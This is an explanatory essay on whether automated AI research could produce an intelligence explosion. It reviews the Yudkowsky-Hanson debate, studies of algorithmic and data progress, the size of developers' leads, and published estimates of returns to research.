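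Measuring intelligence directly would be no easier, because researchers don't agree on what it is or how to put numbers on it. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are based on the logarithm of a player's strength. A program whose rating rises by the same number of points each year is improving linearly by that measure, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent are growing exponentially. So the steady rating gains Yudkowsky saw from each multiplication of computing power look like strongly diminishing returns, even though each gain multiplies a program's strength by the same factor.

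### Why more copies may not be enough

The Jones equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, and for the same reason doubts that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one. This doubt also applies to Ord's lower bound, which holds only if the extra copies are as useful as the equation assumes.

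Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks that depend on each other. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much output AI produces on them per unit of computing power. People do the rest and can move to the tasks where they are most needed.

This table applies his formula to a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, using invented numbers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so weak links strongly limit total research capacity. AI labor and total research capacity are both in human-researcher equivalents.

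| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor | Total research capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | About 3,600 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | About 4,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 99% | 1,000,000 | About 926,000 |

Making AI 100 times more efficient barely helps if it can do only half the tasks. The people can all move to the other half, doubling the effort on each remaining task, but those tasks still limit the whole project. Even with unlimited AI labor, capacity could not exceed 4,000.

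Raising capability alone runs into a different limit. The AI can now do nearly everything, but the same amount of AI labor has to cover more tasks, so total capacity can't exceed the 1,000 people plus the equivalent of 10,000 AI researchers. In an economy, machines can build more machines, but on fixed hardware only better efficiency can enlarge the AI workforce. Tadepalli compares the role of efficiency to that of population growth in Jones's original model.

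A lasting acceleration therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the two conditions are:

- efficiency: λ × η > β
- capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

If efficiency is the measure of technology, η is 1, and the first condition is the same as Eth and Davidson's. The second condition, which is new, is easier to meet when σ is closer to 1, because the laboratory can then work around the remaining human tasks more easily. In the long run, the weaker of the two kinds of progress alone determines whether research speeds up. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is more likely to be the weaker one.

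In this model, people always do some of the research tasks, but research can still accelerate forever if their share shrinks quickly enough. This makes the model more useful than Eth and Davidson's for the period before full automation, though Tadepalli says it is unsuited to the period after it. The model also leaves out experimental compute.

The model also doesn't fully solve the problem with the students, because within a single task it still lets a large amount of mediocre work replace a small amount of excellent work. That may be reasonable for fixing bugs, but it is much less so for choosing research directions. If an AI became better than any human at choosing them, this would appear in the model only as a gain in efficiency, so the model can't represent an explosion that depends on superhuman research judgment.

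## A few insights or many details: what AI progress since 2008 shows

Equations for automated research describe how fast improvements accumulate, but not what the improvements are. Yudkowsky expected the important ones to be a few deep insights into architecture, while Hanson expected many small additions to content. Almost two decades of AI progress provide a partial test, but the results don't fully match either expectation.

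### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023, one reader reviewed the predictions from the debate that events had tested, and judged that Hanson would have been slightly less surprised by the results than Yudkowsky. Other readers disputed several of the verdicts on individual predictions.

| Question | Whom the 2023 scoring favored | Objection or caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Was hand-coded knowledge like Cyc's promising? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Cyc did find paying customers |
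| Which would come first, AI or computer copies of scanned human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said AI | Both men were very unsure about dates |
| Could AI systems easily share content? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers still train most models from scratch |
| Would better algorithms spread from one system to others? | Hanson, who said yes | Yudkowsky may have meant a different kind of improvement |
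| Would progress depend on huge amounts of computing power? | Hanson, who gave hardware more weight | Running a model takes far less than training it |
| Would AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Unclear, leaning toward Hanson, who said yes | A Go program managed without it |
| Would simple architectures work across many fields? | Unclear | Yudkowsky later took credit for this, but his 2008 posts don't clearly predict it |
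| Would progress come from a few insights or many? | Leaning toward Hanson, who said many | The idea behind the transformer is simple |

Yudkowsky lost most clearly on computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996. The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image recognition network whose developers used graphics chips to make it far larger than earlier ones. From then until 2020, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months. Hanson had written in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously."

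Some readers defended Yudkowsky by arguing that researchers in 2008 would have gotten further with today's algorithms than with today's chips. Nobody can run that experiment, but later measurements of how algorithms perform with little compute make the claim less plausible.

How well AI systems share content depends on what counts as content. Developers can adapt a language model to handle images. They can also merge two versions of a model by averaging their parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that two AIs' thoughts would be in different languages. But averaging usually requires the two versions to share their early training, so it doesn't work for models that rival companies trained separately. Content passes between those models mostly as text, when developers train one on another's answers. Yudkowsky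 was therefore largely right that AI systems would differ internally, but Hanson was right that content would spread between them anyway.

The scoring may also overstate how well Hanson did. Someone who shared his doubts in 2008 about learning from raw data would have bet against language models, which learn most of what they know from raw text. A slight lead on eight loosely worded questions is weak evidence for either theory.

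### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The first AlphaGo had learned partly from the games of human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, a search procedure explored where they led, and training then adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the search results. The improved network then made the next search better. AlphaGo Zero was superhuman within three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to that time.

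Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. People had accumulated Go knowledge for centuries, and DeepMind got better results by discarding all of it. The new program was also simpler than its predecessor, with one network instead of two. A single laboratory had pulled far ahead without buying components from a wider market. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky admitted he had lost money betting against such speed. He concluded that foom-like gains don't even require self-improvement.

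Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple, general tools could be superhuman at particular tasks. Computers have long sorted lists better than people can, and AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. He argued that a system as broadly capable as the world economy would need complex combinations of many tools, so finding one more would not put its owner ahead of everyone else. He had made a similar argument in *How Different AGI Software*, written after the first AlphaGo, though he accepted there that a small, secretive team sometimes makes a big advance.

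Hanson's reply is reasonable, but it makes his view harder to test, because he could dismiss any narrow success as one more tool. AlphaGo Zero showed that a machine can sometimes recreate centuries of content in days. Go is unusually well suited to this because a computer can play millions of games quickly and determine the winner of each with certainty. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see the whole map, began by learning from human games. General-purpose language models rely even more on what people have written.

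### Yudkowsky's reassessment

In a 2021 conversation published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed to begin generalizing, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine developers scaling a system past human level without recursive self-improvement. He therefore found it more plausible that AI would stay at interesting but not superintelligent levels for a while before a foom started. He later called the large gains without self-improvement an example of the future's weird surprises.

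He has a point about generality. One fairly simple network can now do many kinds of work that Hanson expected to require many specialized parts. But placing these results on a line between the two men's positions leaves out how developers achieved them. They made simple architectures work by training them with enormous amounts of human content and computing power, which Yudkowsky had expected to matter much less.

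In 2008 he said that smooth progress up to average human ability was unlikely and would count somewhat against his argument about takeoff. Much of the progress since then has been roughly smooth. This doesn't show what happens once AI does most of the research, but it removes a reason to think that only a self-improving AI could reach average human ability.

### Measuring where efficiency came from

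Researchers have also tried to measure the sources of progress directly, and the standard baseline is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits an equation to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the equation, a model's prediction error falls as it gets more parameters and more training text. The equation also lets each parameter and each word of text count for more each year, and that yearly increase is the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress.

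"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given performance level halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, if a training run needed 1,000 chips one year, matching its result would take about 350 the next. But growth in computing power contributed more to the total improvement than better algorithms did.

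This method treats progress as a function of the date, so it can't distinguish a steady stream of new ideas from a few old ideas that work better at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 estimate implies a roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain, and they looked for the changes that had produced it.

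First they trained small transformers, removed or replaced one component at a time, and measured how much extra computing power the altered model needed to match the original. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the gain from switching to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

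Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power to match a weak transformer and 29 times as much to match a stronger one. By extending these trends to the scale of training in 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The shares in this table are based on doublings, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

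| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the explained gain. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few insights can matter more than many refinements. It also weakens the argument that researchers in 2008 mainly lacked the right algorithms, because a transformer would have given them a much smaller advantage on their hardware than on today's. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for the smallest training budgets, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that a decade of Moore's law would bring.

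Large insights can also produce smooth progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers, each trained with more computing power than the last. All of them include the same later improvement, which makes them twice as efficient as plain transformers. The series appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't improve at all when compared with plain transformers, because that advantage is always two times. A steady upward curve therefore doesn't prove that researchers keep making discoveries, and this kind of progress would stall if computing power stopped growing.

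The result depends on extrapolating trends from experiments that used at most about 10^18 operations to training runs more than 10,000 times larger. Researchers have also spent much less effort finding the best settings for large LSTMs than for large transformers, which may exaggerate the difference between them. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two trends by 25%, the two main changes still made up most of the explained gain, though the exact multipliers are much less certain.

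Smaller improvements can also add abilities that measures of efficiency miss, so Hanson's many details may matter more than the table suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long documents. The original transformer could in principle read a passage of any length, but long ones took too much memory to be practical. A change in 2019 greatly reduced the memory needed but made the model slightly worse, and later refinements recovered most of the loss. A measure of training efficiency on short passages would show almost no progress, even though the model had gained an important ability.

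### Better algorithms or better data?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading, because people use it for all progress that growth in computing power doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argues that much of this progress comes from better training data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), two language models with nearly identical architectures and training methods. Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection that included a great deal of mathematics, code and practice questions written to teach the skills that people test models on.

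Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, which he takes to show that better-prepared students can do better with the same natural ability. AI companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. He sees this as a return to the expert systems of earlier decades, except that the experts now supply training examples instead of rules. Because current systems needed so much tailored material, he thought they still lacked something essential about learning and that human-level AI was somewhat further away.

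He presented little detailed evidence but suggested training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same computing power, to see which change helped more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

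If those gains multiplied, the combined gain would be about 44 times, but the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency by only about 15 times. Patel and Han also used small models, which may benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have less capacity to store information. Patel and Han think better recipes mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models mostly doesn't measure. Large runs can otherwise become unstable or run out of memory.

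This experiment and Gundlach's cover different periods and measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Gundlach and colleagues started with LSTMs, so their total includes the switch to the transformer. Patel and Han started in 2019, after that switch. Gundlach and colleagues also measured how well a model predicts a fixed kind of text, which captures little of the benefit of data chosen to teach useful skills. Together, the studies suggest one very large change in architecture around 2017, followed by several years in which data contributed more than changes to the model.

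In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 baseline, reviews both explanations. His best guess is that the computing power needed for a given capability now falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between two and 50. He compares GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold gain each year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, and Ho doubts that the differences between their algorithms can explain a gain that large.

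Ho thinks that better data and a few algorithms whose advantage grows with scale were both important, but he isn't sure they explain the whole gain. Better data seems the more likely explanation for the most recent progress, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He also reports a serious criticism of his own 2024 method, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated annual growth as much as nine times slower. Because the total is so uncertain, nobody can divide it precisely between architecture and content.

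### How content becomes skill

Language models make the division difficult even in principle, because a simple algorithm produces their abilities from the content of text. During the first and longest stage of training, a model reads a passage and predicts the next word. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely, and repeats this over trillions of words. The procedure contains no chemistry or French. But a network that can work through a chemistry problem is better at predicting the last line of a worked solution, so training tends to build that skill.

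Yudkowsky and Hanson can therefore both cite language models as evidence. These models have the simple, general learning algorithm that Yudkowsky considered important, but they can't do much without the accumulated knowledge that mattered to Hanson. Results improve when a transformer replaces an LSTM on the same text, and also when Qwen3's text replaces Llama 2's with nearly the same transformer. In the experiment by Patel and Han, the two kinds of improvement raised benchmark scores mostly independently, so a developer could benefit from either one without the other.

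Content can also determine whether an algorithm works at all. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so the model learns nothing if it never succeeds. Millidge points out that the method began to work well on language models partly because better data had already made them good enough to solve some problems. Epoch AI notes that the same training would probably have been wasted on a small model like GPT-2.

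In reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, as in AlphaGo Zero, a computer can check the answers and the model can keep producing new material to learn from. Hanson's kind of growth could therefore happen inside one company, without a community of developers contributing modules. However, this training starts from a model that has already learned from human writing, and many valuable skills have no automatic check. Patel and Han didn't test data written by AI, so their results don't show how far it can replace new human text. The web collections they compared were mostly different selections from the same stock of pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering those pages again.

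### How far ahead the leaders are

The theories also differ on how far one developer can get ahead. Hanson expected leads to stay small, while Yudkowsky thought a few insights could put one team far ahead. The transformer shows that a major insight doesn't always give its inventors a large lead. Google researchers published it in 2017, and their competitors adopted it.

The gaps between the leading American companies have been small. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's best model 159 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. The best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so these three companies were roughly two to four months behind OpenAI. The margins of error are wide enough that even the order of the companies is uncertain.

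Another comparison is between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they had matched the best closed models after four months on average. In September, Mozilla, which advocates for open models, estimated a similar lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That estimate covers models running on large remote systems. The best open model that fits on one server was much further behind.

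The lag is longer in some fields. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026, and the lag on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly at about seven months. Since 2023, Chinese models as a whole have trailed American ones by an average of seven months in Epoch AI's data, and the gap has always been between four and 14 months.

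Copying helps keep the gap small. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another's answers, which can take much less computing power than learning the same skills from scratch. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities but took only 3% as much computing power to train. But someone has to build the larger model first, so distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead. Developers can also catch up by reading published research, hiring experienced people and making their own discoveries.

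Leading companies are now trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October 2026, and companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning from users. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months as a result. At the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The United States had also tightened Chinese companies' access to rented chips, so a wider gap wouldn't show how much of their earlier progress came from distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

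The size of the gap also depends on the index. The index that gave scores of 65 and 47 had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models. The engineer Sebastian Raschka uses an older, unchanged index to compare models from different years. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier, according to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Most of the open models he tracked were two to six months behind when they came out.

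Leads of a few months fit Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's picture of a project far ahead of everyone else. But these comparisons cover almost only released models, so they would miss an advance that a company kept for its own research. Yudkowsky also expected programmers to do most of the work until an AI crossed a threshold, and the sudden lead to appear only after that. Small gaps before the threshold are evidence against one team already having a decisive secret, but much weaker evidence about how long a four-month lead would stay small if the leader's research suddenly became many times faster.

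## Whether returns to research are high enough to sustain the loop

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, progress keeps speeding up only if returns to research, r, are above 1. Published central estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 to 4, on both sides of that threshold. Most estimates of the loop's current strength, while people still do much of the work, are too low for progress to sustain itself.

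### How to estimate r

Over a period of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency quadruples (two doublings) in a year while research effort doubles once, r is 2. If effort also quadruples, r is 1.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress with research effort in other industries. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

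Ideas can get much harder to find while r stays above 1, although this finding is often cited against an intelligence explosion. Over the period, chip density doubled roughly twenty times, about once every two years, while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. Better chips did not produce more chip engineers, so companies had to keep hiring. If each doubling of density had also doubled the research workforce, progress would have accelerated.

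For software, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r from the history of computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for several fields of AI. Their estimates fell on both sides of 1, with very large uncertainty. Tadepalli collected these and other results.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
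|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values too low to sustain the loop. The estimate for language models is the most relevant, but it depends on two growth rates that outsiders can't observe directly.

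### Why both growth rates are uncertain

AI companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024, so researchers have to infer how fast efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains in the first stage of training, from 1.5-fold for small models to threefold for language models in general. Ho's 2026 estimate for all improvements together is tenfold a year.

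Research effort is just as hard to measure, because it combines researchers with computing power for experiments and for running AI systems that help with research. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by its share of the research budget. The weights make sense if companies spend where it helps most. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year, but no company publishes how it divides its research budget.

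The missing figures could matter a lot. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose such agents took 5% of a laboratory's research budget and their computing power grew 100-fold in a year, while everything else tripled. Research effort would have grown about 3.6-fold, and if efficiency only tripled, r would be 0.86 instead of 1.

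Researchers also have to decide whose effort to count. According to Tadepalli, staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.3-fold a year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector has grown by only about 23%. If laboratories draw many of their ideas from the wider field, counting only their own staff exaggerates how quickly effort has grown. This table shows r for different pairs of estimates.

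| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effort triples (staff and chips at leading laboratories) | Effort grows 2.3-fold (staff at leading laboratories) | Effort grows 23% (staff across the sector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 2.8 | 11 |

The values of r based on staff across the sector are probably too high, because they leave out the rapid growth in computing power for experiments. Even without those values, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.8.

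The method also assumes that both growth rates have been steady. Laboratories have expanded especially quickly since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If efficiency is still catching up with that extra effort, dividing one growth rate by the other underestimates r. But some of the measured efficiency gain may come from larger training runs rather than research, which would make the estimate too high for a laboratory with fixed hardware.

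### What one point of capability must add

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI, as companies use it now, speeds up research enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiplied r by two other elasticities, which measure how much capability rises when efficiency improves and how much research effort rises when capability does. Progress keeps accelerating if the product is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives an r of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the score, which is an elasticity of about 6.5 when capability is defined as the exponential of the score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of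 points, since it lets a developer get twice as much out of the same chips.

They found almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with each point, so they calculated how much it would have to rise. If r is 1, doubling efficiency must double research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point must add about 15% to research effort (as a continuous growth rate, or about 17% with ordinary compounding). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

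Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold speed-up. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

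This is a rough calculation, as its authors say, and its assumptions could be wrong in both directions.

| Assumption | Why it could be wrong | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples each year | Ho's 2026 estimate is tenfold | The required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point |
| Research effort triples each year | This leaves out the recent surge in computing power for coding agents | The required gain rises |
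| Better algorithms raise scores as much as more computing power does | Some algorithms help mainly in larger training runs | The required gain rises on fixed hardware |
| AI makes research four times as fast | Staff probably overestimate the effect, and coding is only part of research | The actual gain falls below 9% |
| AI gave no speed-up in February 2025 | An influential study found that early tools slowed engineers down | The actual gain rises above 9% |
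| Every point adds the same percentage | Recent points have probably added more | The current gain is higher than the average |

Replacing the threefold estimate of efficiency growth with Ho's tenfold one would reverse the result, because 9% is more than 7%. The average over all 16 points could also hide a recent increase in the effect of each point. If research became twice as fast over the first twelve points and twice as fast again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

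They suggest another way to estimate the gain per point without relying on staff surveys. Older research on the tradeoff between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that one extra point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI labor. Total research effort rises by less than that, because AI labor is only one input. If AI labor accounts for 20% of the research budget, one point adds only 3% to 6% to total effort. For one point to add 15%, AI labor would have to account for half of the budget at the higher estimate, or all of it at the lower one.

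Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of their research budgets goes to running AI, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on people and experiments. This supports their conclusion that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself. It also suggests that a rise in this share would be a useful warning sign.

### Separate returns for efficiency and capability

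Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop as it works today. Tadepalli estimates whether research would eventually keep accelerating if AI continued to take over tasks at recent rates. His model requires fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability, so he estimates returns for each. Both must be above 1.

Efficiency returns are the value of r for reducing the computing power that a laboratory needs to run AI researchers. Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates of efficiency growth. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Better algorithms, not counting cheaper hardware, made this about 3.2 times as efficient each year. The other three estimates come from training language models, training image recognition systems, and the small part of training progress that does not depend on scale. The average implies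 that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency returns are 1.07.

Tasks that only humans can do limit how fast research can go. Capability returns are the number of times this speed limit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to research using the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model with a time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Since 2023 the longest time horizon has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software rather than additional computing power. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still required people.

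With his other assumptions, this gives capability returns of 3.45, which means that doubling cumulative research effort would raise the speed limit about 11-fold. Actual research would not become 11 times faster, because the laboratory would still need enough AI labor to approach the limit.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing new values from the range he considered plausible for every input.

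| | Main estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he says the data are too noisy to support a precise probability, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

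The most important input was the speed of efficiency progress. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth had one. Existing estimates of this speed differ by a factor of ten.

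The capability estimate is less certain than it looks. Tadepalli estimated how research is divided between short and long tasks by fitting a curve to only 15 METR tasks, those that took people more than four hours. Fitting the curve to all 27 tasks longer than one hour would reduce the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. If AI is slower to master the messier parts of research, capability could be the real obstacle.

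### Naam's estimate that the loop is far too weak

The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam is much more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which this estimate corresponds to a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with the 0.56 implied by a fourfold speed-up.

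A lower estimate of how much AI helps researchers could explain the whole difference. If r stays at 1 and the other elasticity at 6.5, Naam's range implies that research became 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast over the same 16 points. These speed-ups are plausible if a tool that makes coding four times faster leaves much of the research process unchanged.

Naam argues that research has diminishing returns. Because keeping up the current pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, he argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes two of his other arguments: that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and that in September there was no sign that AI progress was speeding up. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology.

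In October, Naam extended the argument to large groups of AI agents. He argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel helps to solve many problems quickly but does much less to solve harder ones. He found much smaller gains in experiments on groups of agents than those assumed in models that predict an explosion.

This challenges the equation behind most estimates of r, in which a lower λ means more duplicated effort. Eth and Davidson expect λ to be higher for AI than for people. If Naam is right, it could be much lower for the hardest problems, and an r estimated from human researchers would be too high for AI. But his evidence comes from today's agents, and he acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like.

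The blogger Noah Smith, who published both posts, commented that Naam's case depends on many assumptions. The claim that progress has not accelerated has also become harder to defend. A METR study from November 2026, described in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Critics objected that Anthropic had removed important data from the public report, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

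The pace of progress could double even if the loop cannot sustain itself, since AI can give research a large boost that later fades. A lack of visible acceleration is also weak evidence against a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI development with a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. Just above the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, the acceleration is so gradual at first that it looks like ordinary progress. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold if companies keep adding researchers and chips.

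Noahpinion also reports a more general objection by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023, AI models struggled to add four-digit numbers, and three years later AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for AI to improve at it just as suddenly. If so, the loop's current strength would be a poor guide to its strength a year from now. This is a good reason not to treat Naam's estimate as a forecast, but the estimate could still be right for September 2026.

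Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used a separate economic model and reached a conclusion closer to Naam's. According to Noahpinion, they estimated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. As with computer chips, however, the outcome depends mainly on how quickly ideas are getting harder to find compared with how quickly AI is improving.

### The apple-picking model

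Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty explain why AI's contribution might fade in *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026). In their model, possible improvements are like apples at different heights, and an AI can reach only those below a certain height. AI labor is plentiful, so it quickly picks the apples within reach, and more copies of the same AI then find very little.

Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements, each of which would make it 1% faster, and an AI can find the easiest 30. A laboratory runs thousands of copies of the AI, which find all 30 in a week and make the program about 35% faster. After that the copies find nothing more, and further progress depends on people looking for the other 70. If the next model can find 45 of the 100, it adds 15 improvements and makes the program about another 16% faster. Whether the loop continues depends on whether each round of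 improvements is large enough to produce a model that can find substantially more.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this picture. METR researchers had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Based on interviews with contributors, the researchers estimated that human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agent's first improvements were much cheaper, but it made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. These results come from one run on one problem. Human contributors had also already worked on NanoGPT, so many easy improvements may have been gone.

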